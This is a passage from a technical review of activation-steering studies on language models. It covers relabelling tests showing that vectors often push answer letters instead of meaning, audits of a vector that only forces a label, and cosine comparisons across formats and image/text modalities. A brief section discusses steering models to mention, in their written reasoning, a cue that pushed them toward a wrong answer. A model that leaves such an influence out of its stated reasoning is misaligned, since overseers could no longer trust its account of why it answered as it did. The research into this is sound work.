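Under the original labels, a vector that moves the meaning has the same effect as one that moves the answer label, so the usual test cannot distinguish them. Under all five relabellings, the old letters gained more than the meaning did. Gao and colleagues call this pattern "extraction-index following".

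These vectors do carry some meaning. The paper doesn't separate the effect of meaning from that of the letters, but the last three rows allow a rough estimate because each swaps two labels and leaves one in place. Suppose steering adds L to the margin between the old letters and M to the margin between the current meanings. In each of those rows, one of the three vectors has its source and target exactly reversed, so meaning changes its old-letter margin by −M. For each of the other two vectors, one label has stayed in place, so meaning changes the margin by +M/2. These contributions cancel in the average over vectors, leaving an extraction-index effect of L and, by the same argument, a semantic-label effect of M. Over the three rows, L averages 3.63 and M averages 0.92. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 measured under the original labels. By this estimate, about four fifths of the original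 gain came from the letters and about one fifth from meaning.

### Letter or row

When the options always appear in the order A, B, C, the letter C is always in the third row, so a vector that seems to push the model towards C might be pushing it towards the third row. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues crossed six assignments of meanings to identifiers with six row orders and three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions for each vector and test pair. They treated Z and 3 as the counterparts of C because each comes third in its set.

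In one condition, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. If the vector from taboo to expected acts on meaning, X should rise relative to Y. If it acts on the old index, Z should rise relative to X. If it acts on the old row, Y, now in the third row, should rise relative to Z, now in the first.

| Model | Meaning | Old index | Old row |
|---|---|---|---|
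| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The identifier mattered more than the row in all four models, and more than the meaning in three of them. Qwen accounts for 2.20 of the 3.15 points in the meaning column, so it may also account for much of the one-fifth share that meaning seemed to contribute under A/B/C relabelling.

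Most of the effect depends on the particular letters that the model was about to write when the researchers extracted the vector, so the word "index" suggests more abstraction than the results support. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, and it fell in the other models too. The small effect that remains with new identifiers could reflect alphabetical or numerical order, and Gao and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that the model has an abstract notion of "third option".

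The old index's larger gain doesn't come just from models misunderstanding the new labels and falling back on the old ones. The researchers asked each model nine questions about each combination of mapping and identifiers, such as which identifier means taboo, and kept only the 62 of 72 combinations in which the model got at least eight right. They also repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs that models had classified correctly, before steering, under all six A/B/C mappings. The old index still gained more than the meaning (1.46 against 1.03), though the gap is smaller than the headline relabelling figures suggest.

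The problem also extends beyond mean-difference vectors in the residual stream. It appeared with a version of Inference-Time Intervention, which adds vectors to selected attention heads. In the three models where this intervention raised the target answer under the original labels, it raised the old letters by between 6.26 and 7.34 under every relabelling, while its effect on meaning ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

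### Where the letter effect arises

Gao and colleagues repeated the relabelling test at four depths, with vectors of equal length. This time they measured changes in the difference between two options' probabilities, so the numbers are on a smaller scale than the log-likelihood margins above. The meaning column is the old-letter effect minus the reported advantage of old letters over meaning.

| Depth in the network | Old letters | Meaning |
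|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

At half depth, the vectors moved the meaning about twice as much as they moved the old letters. The main experiment steered at three-quarters depth, where the vectors moved the letters more than the meaning. The gain under the original labels was also largest there, so someone who chose the layer by that gain would have picked it over the layer where the meaning moved more.

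The finding about late layers shouldn't be generalized to every vector built from lettered questions. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 7B model at layer 13 of 32, well before the layers where the vectors here mainly moved the answer letter. Their refusal and hallucination vectors kept nearly all of their effect on lettered questions when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B. The methods also differ in other ways, so depth may not be the whole reason.

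Where the researchers read the vector mattered even more. When they read it at the end of the scenario, before the question and options appeared, and still injected it just before the answer, the effect on the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004. At the end of the scenario, the model has no information about which letter will mean what, so the vector can hardly encode a letter.

Reading the vector earlier removed the letter but didn't leave a usable trait vector. The vector's effect on meaning fell from 0.017 to 0.007, and the overall shift in the distribution of answers shrank by about 92 per cent. Scaling it to the original vector's length didn't restore the effect, nor did injecting it where it was read. Earlier activations may well contain the judgement about the chef and the engineer, but adding their mean difference back didn't make the model express it.

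To find which part of the original vector carried the letter effect, Gao and colleagues calculated gradients of the letter scores. For a prompt x and two letters a and b, with z for a logit and h for the activations just before the answer:

g = ∇ₕ [z(a) − z(b)]

This is the direction in which a small change to h raises one letter over the other fastest. They collected such gradients from training prompts and found the few dimensions that best summarised them. Between 4 and 16 dimensions were enough, depending on the model, to capture more than 90 per cent of the squared length of gradients from other prompts. Let U be the matrix whose columns are those dimensions. The steering vector then splits into two parts at right angles:

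v = UUᵀv + (I − UUᵀ)v

The first part contained 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length (about 39 per cent of its length) and kept 96.3 per cent of the vector's effect on the old letters. The second part contained the other 84.6 per cent of the squared length and kept 1.0 per cent of the effect.

Some of that contrast follows from the method. The researchers defined the first part by its influence on letter scores, so the second was bound to have little influence on them, whatever it contains. The more informative finding is that only a small part of the vector affects a lettered test. The researchers also built a vector from the average gradient alone, without trying to represent social norms. At the same length, it moved the old letters almost twice as much as the real steering vector (0.417 against 0.215). The difference between the two letters' rows in the unembedding matrix, which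 can be computed without activations, had 71 per cent of the real vector's effect. A vector can therefore easily score high on lettered questions without representing the trait.

The other 84.6 per cent of the vector barely affects the choice of letter. It might be inert, or it might contain the content that would change a paragraph of prose. Nobody has tested this by adding it to a model that was writing freely.

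### Balancing the mappings

Counterbalancing the letters at extraction should help here too. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues extracted a vector under each of the six mappings, averaged the six vectors and rescaled the average to the length of the original vector.

They reran all 108 conditions. These are the extraction-index effects minus the semantic-label effects, so a positive number favours the old index and a negative one favours meaning:

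| Model | Original vector | Mapping-balanced vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Balancing moved every model towards meaning. Of the three that had favoured the old index, two now favoured meaning, while Mistral still slightly favoured the index. On the original lettered test, the balanced vector looks much worse, with a gain of 1.26 against 4.62 for the original vector. But when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the balanced vector gained 3.91 and the original 2.85. The balanced vector resembles the pure trait vector in the two-axis example, which scored lowest on letters.

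The test is lenient because it used the same six mappings that the vector was built from. Balancing may also not fully solve the problem, since Tan and colleagues randomised their letters and still found differences in steerability. It may remove the constant push towards a letter but still leave the model more responsive to steering in some arrangements than in others.

A vector that follows the meaning of "expected" also does not necessarily improve the model's judgement of what is expected. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped models rank the chef's scenario above the engineer's. With the balanced vector, ranking accuracy was 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points lower than with random vectors, depending on how the model had to answer. There is no obvious reason to expect higher accuracy from adding the same vector to both scenarios. For a general disposition such as leniency, a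 uniform shift is the intended result, but a claim that the vector improves moral discrimination would need different evidence.

### Tasks and models that favour meaning

Gao and colleagues also ran the relabelling test on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the old letters again gained more than the meaning under all five relabellings. Qwen was again an exception, with the meaning gaining more under all five. The old letters' average advantage over the meaning was −1.97 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama, 2.65 for Mistral and 3.09 for Gemma.

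Understanding the task does not seem to be enough to make a model follow meaning. Qwen, which tended to follow meaning, was often the most accurate unsteered model on MNLI. But Gemma showed the strongest letter effect of the four models, even though it was right about 65 per cent of the time, well ahead of Llama and Mistral, and passed every check of the relabellings on NormBank, as Qwen did.

Qwen's result on NormBank depends partly on how one measures it. Across the 108 conditions, it favoured meaning. In the depth test, which used only the letters A, B and C and measured probabilities, all four models, including Qwen, favoured the old letters at three-quarters depth. Both the conditions and the scale changed between the tests, so it is unclear which change reversed Qwen's result.

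On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, steering favoured the meaning over the old letters under all five relabellings, on average across the four models. It raised the probability of the intended meaning by 0.07 to 0.20, and the advantage of the old letters ranged from −0.13 to −0.09. Under one relabelling, two of the four models went against the average.

This is the paper's clearest case of a lettered vector acting mostly on meaning, and it shows that such vectors don't always follow the letter. It is less clear why Social Chemistry 101 differs from NormBank. Its pairs contrast different actions instead of the same behaviour in two contexts, so they may carry a stronger signal of good and bad. The researchers also steered Llama and Mistral at layer 16 and Gemma at layer 20, compared with layers 23, 23 and 31 for NormBank. In the NormBank depth test, moving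 down to the middle layers was enough to make meaning dominate. The difference between the two tasks may therefore come largely from the choice of layer, and running Social Chemistry 101 at the later layers would settle whether it does.

### A repair that changed the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a vector that seemed to correct faulty reasoning. Their main model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to decide whether one statement entails or contradicts another, and it answered "entailment" almost every time. That answer is right for "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". In one run, the model recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions.

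The vector was the model's average activation at layer 13 of 16 on contradictions it had got right, minus the average on those it had got wrong. Adding the vector on the types of question that the model had been failing raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. The other answers could not have changed, because the vector was switched off everywhere else.

Their test, "cross-rule transfer", removes that protection. The researcher finds rules that use the same answer labels and on which the unsteered model is at least 95 per cent accurate, adds the vector to every question, and looks at the new errors. Yuan and Vlachos count the intervention as a repair if accuracy stays high, and as a label override if accuracy collapses and nearly all the errors give the label that the vector was supposed to restore. Relabelling changes which letter is right for the same question, whereas cross-rule transfer keeps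 the labels and uses questions for which the other label is right.

The vector doesn't improve Llama's ability to tell a contradiction from an entailment. On 500 entailments, steering reduced the model's accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent and increased its wrong "contradiction" answers from 2 to 298. Five random samples of 500 gave nearly the same result, as did a vector extracted with principal component analysis instead of the mean difference (44.2 per cent).

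Yuan and Vlachos then compared steering with a plain logit bias, which adds a constant of 3.0 to the score of the target label. On three other reasoning tests of 100 questions each, both interventions gave Llama accuracies of 50, 29 and 46 per cent, compared with 50, 71 and 54 per cent before steering. The accuracies before and after steering add up to 100 per cent on each test because steering changed every answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", even on the first test, where accuracy stayed at 50 per cent.

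The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the bias to imitate the vector's effect on the logits, and any two interventions that make a model give the same answer to everything must get the same scores. A timing experiment provides better evidence. Llama wrote out some reasoning before it gave its label, so the researchers could steer each part of the response separately. Steering only at the label recovered all the contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning recovered none. Within a single response, then, the vector affected the label directly rather than through the reasoning before it.

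The paper is unclear about which way the vector points. The main text approximates it as the average for entailment minus the average for contradiction, but adding that vector would push the model towards the answer it was already giving. An appendix instead compares 100 contradictions that the model answered correctly with 100 that it answered incorrectly. Correct answers ended in "contradiction" and incorrect ones in "entailment", so correct minus incorrect points towards "contradiction". Only the appendix version fits the results, since adding the vector produced false contradictions.

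The same construction causes the confound, because being right and saying "contradiction" coincide perfectly in the two groups. The difference between the group means therefore had to include the label, just as it does in lettered pairs where C always means expected. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge this and suggest balancing the groups or removing the label's direction from the vector, but they do not report testing either remedy. They also did not measure the angle between the vector and the difference of the two labels' unembedding rows, which would have tested their explanation directly.

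Some of the reported controls are hard to interpret. A vector computed from randomly shuffled groups also changed every entailment answer to contradiction. The paper attributes this to a correlation between labels and outcomes that shuffling preserves, but shuffling should break that correlation. More likely, shuffling leaves only a small random difference between the groups, which may still lie mainly along the direction in which the activations vary most. If that is the label direction, scaling the vector up to a fixed length would produce a strong label vector with a random sign.

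The dose results don't fit the paper's argument well either. The paper says no dose restores contradictions without damaging entailments. Yet its table for steering without the protective switch shows 100 per cent accuracy at doses of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, on the original data and on one of the other reasoning tests. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the dose the audit used. If those entries cover both kinds of question, the weaker doses restored contradictions without damaging entailments. If they cover contradictions alone, the unsteered entry of 69.6 per cent cannot be right, because the model recognised no contradictions without steering.

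Even complete success at a low dose would not rule out a label bias. Suppose the unsteered model favours "entailment" by 6 logits on true entailments and by 2 on contradictions. It answers "entailment" to everything, but subtracting 4 from each margin makes every answer correct. The subtraction corrects a badly placed threshold without adding any reasoning, because the model already distinguished the two cases. Passing cross-rule transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a repair than Yuan and Vlachos' classification implies.

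Only one model, the 1B Llama, has a valid main audit. Gemma-4-E4B also met the competence requirement, at 98.9 per cent, but the paper reports no audit of it. Qwen 3.5 9B fell far below the threshold, with only 45.2 per cent of the entailments right before steering, and its accuracy rose to 74.2 per cent after steering. The researchers say that its vector pointed towards "entailment" and offer the result only as supplementary evidence. A test on a subset of MNLI, where accuracy fell from at least 95 per cent to 35.4 per cent, suggests that the collapse isn't limited to their generated sentences.

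Steering had a different kind of format effect on a distilled DeepSeek model. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 100 per cent on two of the reasoning tests, because its unsteered responses had almost never contained an answer in the required form. Steering seems at least to have made the model answer in that form. Whether it did more is uncertain, since a search for label words anywhere in the unsteered responses to the first test found only 12 per cent correct. Yuan and Vlachos describe the vector as injecting a label, but giving every question the same label could not score 100 per cent on a test with equal numbers of both labels, and the steered answers to the first test were mixed.

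Cross-rule transfer also applies only partly to traits. A reasoning repair should leave correct answers alone, but a sycophancy vector is meant to make a model more sycophantic where it wasn't before, so it may be working as intended when it changes answers to questions the model used to handle well. Llama's false contradictions could likewise come from a greater tendency to judge statements contradictory, however the answer is worded, or from a preference for the word "contradiction". Asking the steered model to answer A or B, or yes or no, with the vector frozen would distinguish these explanations. The researchers tried those labels on the unsteered model, which still missed every contradiction, but they don't report testing the frozen vector with them.

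### From relabelled options to prose

A vector that fails the relabelling test can still act on meaning when the model answers without letters. Gao and colleagues applied their frozen NormBank vectors in three further formats and divided each effect by its spread across items. The average scaled effect was 4.94 with the original letters and zero with A and C exchanged. It was 5.49 when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected", and 4.71 when they answered with invented codewords such as "dax" and "wug". The effect was positive for every model and every vector in both the word and codeword formats.

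The size of these averages can't be compared between formats, but their direction is informative. With the exchanged letters, the vector pushed towards both the old letter and the meaning, and the two effects cancelled. With words, there was no old letter to favour, so the push towards the meaning became visible. Free text has no option letters either, so a vector that does poorly under relabelling may still work there.

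Answering with a word is still very different from writing a paragraph, and a vector could raise the word "expected" without changing any judgement about social norms. Gao and colleagues built such a vector from prompts that contained only the label, with no scenario. It produced a gain of 2.62 when models answered in words but no more than 0.28 in the other formats. The effect on codewords is harder to explain this way, because the codewords never appeared during extraction. But the key that defined them listed taboo first and expected third, in the same order as the original letters, so part of the effect could come from order.

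A vector that still works after the answer labels are swapped may not work in free text. The refusal vector kept its effect when A and B were swapped, but it left refusals in free text unchanged. Swapping the letters rules out a preference for one letter, but the model is still choosing between two answers already written for it. It doesn't have to write a refusal itself, sustain it over several sentences, or decide whether the request calls for one.

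Relabelling is most useful for judging how far to trust a lettered score. If the effect stays with the old letters, the score is poor evidence of control over the trait. The mapping-balanced vector would be a natural candidate for a free-text test, since it lost nearly three quarters of its gain on lettered answers and did better with words. Gao and colleagues ran their free-text experiment only on the published Llama 2 vectors, so whether balancing the labels improves steering in free text remains untested.

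## Vectors extracted separately from different formats

Researchers can also build a separate vector from each format and check whether the vectors point the same way, rather than moving one frozen vector to a new format. If lettered questions and written answers gave the same direction for sycophancy, that would be weaker evidence of a single trait behind both than it seems, and unrelated directions would also be weaker evidence against one than they seem. This is because the similarity of two vectors depends on everything they contain, while their effect on a trait may depend on only a small part.

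### Cosine similarity and chance

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposites.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random unit vectors u and v are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations above the mean for random directions.

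The cosine of 0.05 is also very small. Squaring it gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 0.25%.

The cosine between two vectors can be a poor guide to whether they affect a trait in the same way. Two nearly orthogonal vectors for risk-taking, for instance, could both change how a model gambles. Suppose the first number in each vector represents the trait, the second represents quirks of lettered questions and the third represents quirks of prose. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1 but move the trait by the same amount, while (1, 3, 0) and (−1, 3, 0) have a cosine of 0.8 but move it in opposite directions.

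### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied relations between words, such as antonym, synonym, or present and past tense, which are much simpler concepts than traits. Their prompts give a few examples of a relation and leave the last one open: hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?. For each of seven relations, they wrote 50 prompts in each of three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English). They ran these prompts on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

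A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, chosen because they matter most for picking up a task from examples. Opiełka and colleagues found these heads with activation patching. They broke the pattern in a prompt (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?), so that the model no longer had a reason to answer "dirty". Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much of the answer came back:

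effect of a head = P(correct answer with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer without)

They averaged this over relations and formats and kept the heads with the largest effects.

Their own "concept vectors" are also sums of head outputs, but from heads chosen by representational similarity analysis. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs on every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They then correlated the ranking of those cosines with a table containing a 1 for each pair of prompts that illustrate the same relation, regardless of format, and a 0 otherwise. A head scores well if, for example, its outputs for antonym prompts are similar across English, French and multiple choice.

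The top five heads from the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top fifty had between 1 and 15 heads in common.

Function vectors depended heavily on format. Those for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven relations. Concept vectors averaged 0.55 and grouped mainly by relation. Function vectors still split by format when the model had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a word, so the answer letters don't explain the split. A difference in which heads matter in each format doesn't fully explain it either, because three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and their outputs for the same relation were still nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice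 prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors stand for something like "antonym in multiple choice" rather than "antonym", since a shared concept should show up in the cosine. But the 0.90 limits what the cosine could have shown. Suppose that each vector is f + c, where f is the same for every relation in a given format, c belongs to the relation, and all the parts are at right angles to one another. Two different relations in the same format then have a cosine of

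‖f‖² / (‖f‖² + ‖c‖²)

If the format-specific part, f, accounts for 0.90 of a vector's squared length, the part that represents the relation, c, accounts for only 0.10. The cosine between the two formats' vectors could then be 0.10 even if c is the same in both and only f differs. The paper calls the vectors "nearly orthogonal" without giving a figure, and 0.10 would fit that description. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would show whether the two formats share c.

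The steering results fit a mixture of this kind. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts, with three examples of one relation and two of English-to-French translation, which unsteered models tended to continue with a translation. They added a vector at the last token to push the model back towards the first relation. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. These are the tokens that gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector:

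| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts gave a French antonym, since "su" begins a French word for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice prompts gave the bracket used around the answer letters in those prompts.

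The pattern held beyond this single query. Function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched. When the formats differed, function vectors often lost their effect, especially if they came from multiple choice, while concept vectors more often kept a smaller one. The test somewhat favored concept vectors, because the researchers chose the heads for these vectors for consistency across the same three formats that the test used. They also used antonym prompts to choose the steering strength and number of heads that gave the best average effect across formats. A format not used to choose the heads would be a harder test.

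A Spanish version of the ambiguous prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. On these prompts, an antonym vector built from English prompts made the model produce the Spanish antonym, which comes closer to showing that the concept vector represents the relation itself.

However, concept vectors did almost nothing without examples in the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the vectors can strengthen a task that is already present but cannot start one. This would be a serious limit for a trait vector, which is usually meant to produce behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for. The result also shows that the most consistent representation of a concept need not be the one that causes the output.

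Patching between formats gives the strongest sign that near-orthogonal function vectors share something. When the researchers patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the best single head raised the probability of the correct word by 0.23 on average. Part of that gain may come from removing the head's misleading output rather than supplying the right one. In the other direction, the best head added only 0.02. The paper doesn't give a comparable figure for patching within multiple choice, so the small effect may only mean that a single head has little influence there, whatever format its output comes from.

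Patching replaces one head's output with another of ordinary size, whereas steering in the 70B model added ten times the summed outputs of five heads. If nine tenths of the vector represents format, adding that much of it could easily make the model produce brackets before it produces antonyms.

### From text to images and back

Vectors built by subtracting one half of each pair from the other avoid part of this problem, because anything common to a format cancels out. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used such vectors for the largest change of format so far. They studied three models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid) that use the same weights to generate text and images one token at a time, with each image token representing a piece of the picture.

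The text vectors come from 100 pairs of short sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with activations read at the last word. For the image vectors, an image editor made a happier and a sadder version of each of 100 generated pictures, keeping everything else the same, and the activations were averaged over all the image tokens. Each vector is the mean difference in activations between the two versions, scaled to length 1. Vectors were built this way for eight concepts, and each was added to the tokens that the model generated, both in the vector's own modality and in the other one.

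A judge model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, saw a steered and an unsteered output in random order and had to say which showed more of one pole, for example which was happier. Ties counted as failures. The share of correct answers, plotted against steering strength, gives a curve, and the normalised area under it (AUC) is 1 if the judge is right at every strength. Zeng and colleagues then divide the AUC of the transferred vector by that of the native one:

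recovery on images = AUC(text vector on images) / AUC(image vector on images)

Recovery on text is the same ratio with the roles reversed.

In UniAR, steered at the middle layers, average recovery was 0.84 on images and 0.74 on text. The figures for each concept are more useful here because they can be compared with the cosines between the text and image vectors:

| Concept | Cosine | Recovery on images | Recovery on text |
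|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue or red) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth (far or near) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Position (left or right) | −0.02 | 0.07 | not reported |

The two depth vectors were about as dissimilar as random directions, yet each worked nearly as well in the other modality as that modality's own vector. The colour vectors had the highest cosine similarity, but the image vector had less than half the text vector's effect on writing. The choice of layer may explain this, since at early layers the image vector had 1.21 times the text vector's effect.

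UniAR's own image vector could move objects to the left or right with moderate success, while the text vector could not, so the judge did not credit a vector merely for disturbing the picture. The judge agreed with human raters moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the high recovery ratios to weak native image vectors. At the middle layers, recovery on images averaged 1.23 in Emu3.5 and 1.29 in Liquid, well above UniAR, but the native image vectors in those two models had AUCs of only 0.44 and 0.43, against 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying average recovery by average native AUC gives a rough AUC for the text vectors of 0.54 in Emu3.5, 0.55 in Liquid and 0.70 in UniAR, so the text vectors had smaller effects in the two models with higher recovery.

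Zeng and colleagues also chose a separate range of strengths for each setting, up to the point where outputs began to break down. On images, the maximum strength for text vectors was 1.5 times that for image vectors in UniAR and about three times in the other two models. The results therefore show that a direction carried over, but not that a vector worked equally well at a fixed strength.

### Does cosine predict carry-over?

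Zeng and colleagues report a moderate rank correlation of 0.38 between cosine and recovery, over seven concepts, three depths and three models (they left out position). It varies so much between models and directions that the overall figure is of little use. They also correlated cosine with the transferred vector's own AUC, which doesn't depend on how good the native vector was:

| Model and output | Correlation with recovery | Correlation with AUC |
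|---|---|---|
| UniAR, images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR, text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5, images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5, text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid, images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid, text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues point out that in each model, recovery correlates with cosine in the direction where native steering is strongest and the ratio is most reliable. That would explain the first column, but the second column doesn't use the ratio, and there the correlation for text falls to 0.04 in Emu3.5 and to a non-significant 0.35 in Liquid. The first-column correlations for text in those two models therefore seem to depend heavily on the native vectors in the denominator. Only the result for images in UniAR is strong on both measures, and its 21 data points are seven concepts measured at three depths, so they carry less information than 21 separate concepts would.

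Noise in the vectors does not explain the low cosines. Most vectors barely changed when the researchers rebuilt them from random halves of the pairs (cosines of at least 0.91). The exceptions were the image vectors for emotion and position in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where the cosine between the vectors from the two halves ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. If that cosine is 0.45, the vector from all the pairs should have a cosine of about 0.79 with its noise-free version. Noise of that size would reduce a true cosine of 0.50 to about 0.40, not to the 0.02 that Zeng and colleagues found for emotion in Liquid. The text vector in that case still steered images as well as the image vector did.

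The cosines in UniAR were high even though the model's text and image activations occupy quite separate regions. The average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image, but the step from sad to happy pointed in a similar direction in both regions. Comparing raw activations would have been misleading, because even a random text activation and a random image activation had a cosine of 0.65. Activations tend to point roughly the same way, so the chance level of 1/√d, which assumes random directions, doesn't apply to them.

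Random directions are also a weak baseline for a claim about one specific concept. Happiness, cleanness and calm are all pleasant, so a happiness vector from text might also align with a cleanness vector from images. Cosines between different concepts would show how much of the 0.47 for emotion is specific to emotion.

A vector can also have a clear effect in the other modality without acting on the trait it was named for. Zeng and colleagues extracted one text vector from pairs of English sentences and their French translations. When added to images, it produced mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and, unexpectedly, more feminine-looking people. A picture of a house has no language, so the vector must have carried associations with French as well as the language itself. A vector for low image resolution made the model's writing vaguer and shortened it from 65 words to 36. Other vectors of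 the same magnitude, including random ones, left it at 57 to 73 words. The effect is therefore specific to that vector, but whether vague writing and a blurred photograph show the same trait depends on how broadly one defines it.

### Vectors built from different cues and datasets

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* varies the source material rather than the response format. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a cue towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. The vectors were intended to make the models mention the cue in their written reasoning. Most were mean differences in activations between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't.

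In Gemma-3 12B, the only model that steering reliably affected, the vectors for three of the four cues had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the fourth had slightly negative cosines with all three. Vectors from two of the datasets, GPQA and MMLU, had a cosine of 0.78. The vector from a third dataset, BBH, had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU questions. The researchers added the BBH vector at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10, and the layers in between may turn the BBH vector into something more like the MMLU vector.

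The paper also compares vectors built in different ways and concludes that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction. This evidence is weaker, because the cosines between mean-difference and optimised vectors (0.04 or less) come from GPQA with the professor cue, where even in the 12B model the mean-difference vector raised mentions by only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The vectors had similarly large effects on MMLU (24 to 28 points), but the paper doesn't give their cosines there.

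It is also possible that many other vectors would have worked on MMLU. The effect there was 28, 26 and 28 points at steering strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so tripling the strength added nothing. Perhaps the effect had reached a ceiling, since the model already mentioned the cue in 89 per cent of cases at the middle strength. About three quarters of the answers that had left out the cue now mentioned it, and only about 5 per cent of the others stopped doing so, which shows that the change was not random. But the paper reports no steering with random vectors, so it is unclear how much the vector's direction matters.

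High cosines did not reliably predict effective steering either. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from the three datasets had cosines of 0.33 to 0.46 with one another, although steering had almost no effect on two of those datasets. In Gemma-3 4B, where steering barely worked, vectors built from template answers for the four cues had an average cosine of 0.88. The templates may well share wording across cues, which would make the vectors similar whether or not they captured a disposition to disclose.

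### Where the activations are read

Changing the format often changes the token position at which researchers read the activations, and that alone can produce a different vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied the source text and the position but built and added the vector the same way each time. The 20 target behaviours included mentioning coffee, writing with many emojis and refusing. The researchers counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

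| Source text | Read at the last token | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These are success rates averaged over three models, at the best layers and dose for each condition. The best source is an instruction that asks for the behaviour without giving an example, and the worst is text that shows the behaviour throughout. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector comes from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour, not from text in which it has already done so.

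Averaging over an answer can still work when the behaviour continues from word to word, as a style does, because the model is about to produce more of it at many positions. Ye and colleagues tested 16 word-relation tasks where this doesn't happen, since the task is finished once the model has written the answer. In these tasks, vectors read just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included it.

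Vectors from different formats are harder to compare when they are also read at different positions. Zeng and colleagues read their text vectors at the word "happy" but averaged their image vectors over the whole picture, so a low cosine similarity between the two could be due to the reading position as well as the modality.

Ye and colleagues also tested how much of the steering effect the overlap between two vectors accounts for, which a cosine does not measure. They took vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer, and removed the component along a vector extracted just before the behaviour. The success rate fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.23 to 0.15 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen2.5 7B.

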